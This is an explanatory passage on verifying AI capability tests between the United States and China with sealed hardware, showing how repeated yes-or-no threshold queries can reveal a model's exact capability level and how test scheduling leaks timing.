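In a warhead inspection, a "pass" only confirms the owner's statement that the object is a warhead, but an AI test may reveal something its owner has never disclosed. If American officials agree to test an unreleased model for the ability to break into power grids, and the sealed hardware shows that the model crossed the threshold, Beijing learns that the model has this ability, which the hardware was supposed to keep secret. The hardware still hides how the model does it, which protects against proliferation but doesn't keep the test from revealing the capability.

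These methods therefore suit claims that a government is willing to make publicly. A laboratory could prove that it ran an agreed test before releasing a model, or used no more computing power than it declared. Proving that a model is below a danger threshold reveals more, but a government might accept this if the threshold is high and both sides already expect the answer. Refusing the test would also reveal something if the other country had passed it.

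Repeated questions leak more information. Suppose capability comes in 20 levels and the American model is at level 14. Beijing may choose a new threshold each time it asks, and receives only a yes or a no.

| Question | Answer | Levels still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10? | Yes | 11–20 |
| Above 15? | No | 11–15 |
| Above 12? | Yes | 13–15 |
| Above 13? | Yes | 14–15 |
| Above 14? | No | 14 |

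Five answers are enough to find any of the 20 levels, because each can rule out about half of those that remain. With 1,000 levels, ten answers would be enough. Even if the sealed machine worked perfectly every time, Beijing would still learn the exact figure.

The two governments could prevent this by agreeing on one threshold in advance and refusing to test against any other. But if they repeated that test every month, the first "yes" would reveal to within a month when the model reached the threshold. Adding a second threshold would show how fast American models were improving. Testing once a year would hide the timing better, though a model could then stay above the threshold for almost a year before the other side found out.
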